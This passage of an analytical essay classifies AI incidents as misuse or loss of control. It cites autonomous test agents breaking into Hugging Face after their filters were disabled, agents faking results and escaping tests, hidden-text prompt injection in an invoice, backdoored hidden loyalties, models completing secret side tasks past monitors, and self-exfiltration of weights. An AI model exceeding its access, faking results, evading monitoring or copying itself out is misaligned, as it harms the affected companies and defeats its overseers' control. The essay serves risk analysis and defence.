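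Those are OpenAI's own results, and some are preliminary. They offer limited help with the next test because a filter that blocks hacking would also stop OpenAI from measuring how well a model can hack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

Hugging Face couldn't tell from the damage that no human was behind the attack. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The companies connected their two investigations only after OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. A defender has to fix the same vulnerabilities whether the attack comes from a criminal or an unsupervised test.

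This was not the only such case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. However, faking a result is much less serious than breaking into another company.

### Cases that mix the two

In the Hugging Face attack, a system caused harm that resembled misuse, although nobody intended it. In most of the following cases, a person intends harm, but the model also behaves in ways that its developer, its user or even the attacker doesn't want.

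| Case | Whose goal the harm serves | Who might stop it | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person releases an autonomous agent to do damage | The person's, at least at first | The company running the model, or the targets' defenders | Safeguards against misuse, if the model has any |
| An outsider takes over someone else's agent | The outsider's | The agent's user or developer | The model's resistance to planted instructions, and limits on its access |
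| Somebody trains a secret loyalty into a model | The hidden master's | The developer or an auditor | Security of the training process, and alignment testing |
| A thief loses control of a stolen model | The thief's, then the model's own | The thief or outside defenders | Security of the weights, and the thief's own controls |
| A model knowingly helps a harmful user | The user's | The developer | The model's training to refuse |
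| A model copies out its own weights | The model's own | The developer, until the copy has left | Alignment training, monitoring and security of the weights |

### Releasing an agent on purpose

OpenAI expects threat actors to build groups of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack and aim them at chosen targets. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the danger from an agent "explicitly trained and instructed to carry out nefarious acts", according to CBS News.

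Someone who releases such an agent may also lose control of it. Suppose an extortionist tells a group of agents to attack banks in one country and to copy themselves onto every machine they enter. Within a week they have spread to hospitals in the extortionist's own city. The extortionist tries to stop them, but the server that relayed the orders has gone offline. Releasing the agents was misuse, and the damage to the hospitals is also loss of control. Calling the attack only misuse would wrongly suggest that arresting the extortionist would end it.

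The operator who sent instructions for up to 100,000 unsupervised steps to Symantec's decoy came fairly close to such a release. If agents like these depend on a company's service, the company can cut them all off by closing the account, provided it notices. If they run on an open-weight model, defenders may have to find and remove every copy.

### Taking over somebody else's agent

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or documents that an agent reads as it works. For example, an accountant asks an agent to sort a folder of invoices. One invoice contains an instruction in tiny white type to send the clients' bank details to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

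The attacker intends harm, so this is misuse, but many of the usual safeguards would check the accountant, who has a real identity, a clean record and a harmless request. From the accountant's side, the case looks more like misalignment, because the agent has acted against its user. Measures designed for untrustworthy agents would therefore help more than an identity check. The firm could let the agent read invoices but not send emails, or require a person to approve each message that leaves the company.

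More capable models aren't necessarily much harder to subvert. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 resisted malicious attacks on agents about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider agents particularly vulnerable because they give attackers more ways in than chatbots do.

The Hugging Face attack shows that something similar can happen without an outsider. Each agent had its own task, but messages from other agents persuaded many to abandon it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active on the board before and during the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes. Training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources would therefore help against both criminals and misbehaving agents.

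### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe hidden loyalties as one route to a coup. A model with a hidden loyalty secretly serves someone other than its apparent user. One way to create such a model is to give it a backdoor, by planting training examples that teach it to behave differently when it sees a particular trigger. For example, a ministry's model might give sound advice on every contract except those involving one supplier, which it always finds a reason to recommend.

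If an outsider planted the backdoor, the harm serves that person's goal, but the ministry sees only a model that works against it. Alignment testing is therefore one of the main ways to detect this kind of misuse, though it may not find much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that narrowly targeted backdoors are especially difficult to catch. The company had seen no successful attack of this kind through a government's use of its models and thought one unlikely to succeed. But it has limited visibility into government use, and it did not monitor how customers used the version it makes for national security work.

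The same report gives some evidence about how well a model can hide its actions. Testers told Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time when its reasoning was monitored. If attempts were independent, it would succeed three times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. That low rate is reassuring about a plan with many steps, but less so about a backdoor that has to work only once, such as one that leaks a password. Newer models may also hide their actions better.

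A model could also plant a loyalty in another model without a human directing it. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that Opus 4.6 would pass on a harmful goal to its successors when it helps write training data, partly because the model shows almost no sign of a tendency to do this and partly because it would have to alter a large amount of data. But an investigator who found a backdoor might be unable to tell from the model alone whether a spy or an earlier model had put it there. Checking the training data helps against both, but finding out who was responsible requires records of which people or models wrote it.

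### A thief without the developer's controls

A thief who intends to use a stolen model may be unable to control it. There is no publicly known case of a thief losing control of a stolen model, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the danger. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and never meant to release it. If a criminal group had stolen that model and told it to collect passwords from one company, it might have broken into several others in the process.

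OpenAI eventually noticed its agents because a security tool raised an alert, and its staff could rebuild the affected systems. A gang with a few rented servers would have much weaker monitoring and good reason not to ask for help, since reporting the problem would mean admitting the theft. The original developer might recognise its model's behaviour from the victims' reports but couldn't switch off the stolen copy.

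Weight theft should therefore count as a source of loss-of-control risk as well as misuse risk. This strengthens the case for good security on models whose tendencies worry their developer, even models with no special weapons capabilities. The case is especially strong for experimental models, because a developer may have tested their behaviour less thoroughly than that of a model it plans to sell.

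### A model that knows what it is helping with

According to Anthropic's February report, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to harmful use in new tests where they operated a computer through its screen. They sometimes gave minor help with developing chemical weapons and with other serious crimes, even though they recognised what the work was for. In a typical jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker disguises a request so that the model doesn't recognise the harm or doesn't apply its rules.

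When a model helps a user cause harm, the case is misuse because the harm would serve the user's goal. It is also misalignment if the model recognises the harm and acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic therefore includes cooperation with harmful users in a model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour, along with harmful acts the model takes by itself.

The right fix depends on whether the model recognised that it was helping with misuse. If it did not, the developer can train it to spot disguised requests. If it recognised the misuse and helped anyway, the developer has to change how it responds to requests it recognises as harmful. A separate classifier could block the help in either case, which is one reason to have safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement.

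The finding isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 had plans of its own, since giving in too easily to a user is nearly the opposite of secretly resisting people. Anthropic found no sign of consistent dangerous goals and rated the risk of the model sabotaging an organisation's work as very low but not negligible. However, the tests may understate the model's willingness to help with misuse, because Anthropic says the model's suspicion that it was being tested moderately affected how readily it cooperated. The company has since raised its broad rating of misalignment risk to "low", mentioning recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

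### A model that copies itself out

In the version of self-exfiltration that Anthropic describes, a model would copy its own weights to an outside server, set up the software it needs to run there, and then earn or steal enough money and computing power to keep running. This is loss of control if no human asked for it. It also makes misuse easier, because the outside server would probably be less secure than Anthropic's own systems, and a criminal might steal the weights from it.

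That danger would remain even if the model achieved nothing. Suppose a copy runs out of money after two days and stops. Its weight files could stay on a badly protected rented server for months, and whoever found them would have a frontier model without the developer's filters.

Many security measures work against both human thieves and models. Limits on outgoing data slow down both, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights can stop an intruder or an agent that has obtained one employee's credentials. Other measures, such as background checks on employees or monitors that read a model's reasoning, work against only one of them.

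Anthropic thought it would be difficult for Opus 4.6 to exfiltrate itself successfully. It expected that the model would have to spell out its plan in its reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It also thought that a copy would struggle to pay for its own operation. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview still listed self-exfiltration as a possible route to harm.

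One weakness in this defence is that a model inside a company resembles an insider more than an outside attacker. Anthropic doesn't design its security to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. An AI agent that maintains those systems may have similar access. If so, a misaligned model could exploit the same gap as a bribed engineer, and closing it would reduce both risks.

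### Does better alignment help attackers?

Security can reduce both misuse and loss of control, but the techniques that make a model follow instructions may not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from an argument by philosopher Simon Friederich that a completely aligned AGI would do whatever its operators want. A group that controlled such a system could use it to dominate everyone else, whereas a misaligned system would be a poor tool for this.

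The argument also applies to techniques developers use now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of those human judgements with another model's. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make the model more honest or obedient. All three help whoever holds a model, whether a hospital or a dictator, to make its behaviour predictable. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

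The agents in the Hugging Face attack were skilled attackers but would have made unreliable tools for a criminal, because they ignored their assigned tasks and broke some of their own machines while experimenting. OpenAI predicts that threat actors will refine such groups of agents, and part of that work would be getting the agents to follow instructions. This is an alignment problem, so solving it would also help criminals.

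One reply is that an aligned system need not obey whoever holds it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a system aligned with the interests of everyone whose welfare matters would leave out no group that someone could turn it against. It would refuse to help a terrorist or a dictator and, if capable enough, could probably resist most attempts to trick it.

Current models are only partly aligned. Anthropic tried to give Opus 4.6 broad values such as honesty and concern for others, and believes it largely succeeded, yet the model still knowingly gave small amounts of help with serious crimes. A partly aligned model may be the most useful kind to an attacker, because it follows instructions well enough to carry out a plan but doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests.

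The reply becomes much weaker once someone has stolen the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the thief can then replace the model's values using the same techniques as its designer. The thief would keep the part of alignment that makes the model follow instructions and discard the part that makes it refuse.

If a developer built a model whose values nobody could change, a thief couldn't redirect it, but the developer couldn't fix any mistakes in those values either. Safety researchers often aim for the opposite property, corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it. This helps the developer repair the model, but it also makes a stolen copy easier to redirect. In principle, a model could accept changes only from its rightful owner, but a thief who controls the hardware can also control the evidence the model uses to identify that owner.

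This is the strongest part of the case for a trade-off, although its size is uncertain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and examine only a few techniques. Even without any concern for safety, companies would make their models follow instructions because customers pay for models that do, so alignment research may add less to misuse risk than the argument suggests. A stolen model that is misaligned could also do damage that the thief never wanted.

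The trade-off is a better argument for protecting the weights of well-aligned models than for leaving models misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also identify social measures that should reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as independent risk assessments, identity checks for customers and less pressure to race. In their view, publishing weights is harder to judge because in some situations it would probably reduce one risk while increasing the other.

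### What the distinction can sort

The distinction between misuse and loss of control is most useful for classifying incidents by cause. The test is whose goal the harm served. It correctly separates the Hugging Face attack from an extortionist's, even though the victim would see much the same damage, and investigators can use it to decide whether to look for a culprit or a fault in training. The test fails when the goal changes partway through, as when a stolen model starts pursuing a goal other than the thief's, and it can't be applied when nobody knows who planted a backdoor.

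The distinction between misuse and loss of control is less reliable for choosing safeguards. Account bans work mainly against people and better training rewards mainly against misalignment, but sandboxes, limits on an agent's access, monitoring and weight security protect against both risks. If a company split its safeguards between a misuse team and a loss-of-control team, each might assume the other was paying for the shared ones. The hijacked agent also shows that a measure developed for one risk may be the best protection against the other.

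The distinction is least useful for deciding who is responsible. No threat actor attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran the test, turned off the filters and continued after several warnings. If a criminal had hijacked the same agents through the same weaknesses, the criminal would deserve much of the blame, but OpenAI would still have ignored the same warnings. Responsibility depends on who knew about the danger and could have stopped it, which can be more than one person or company.
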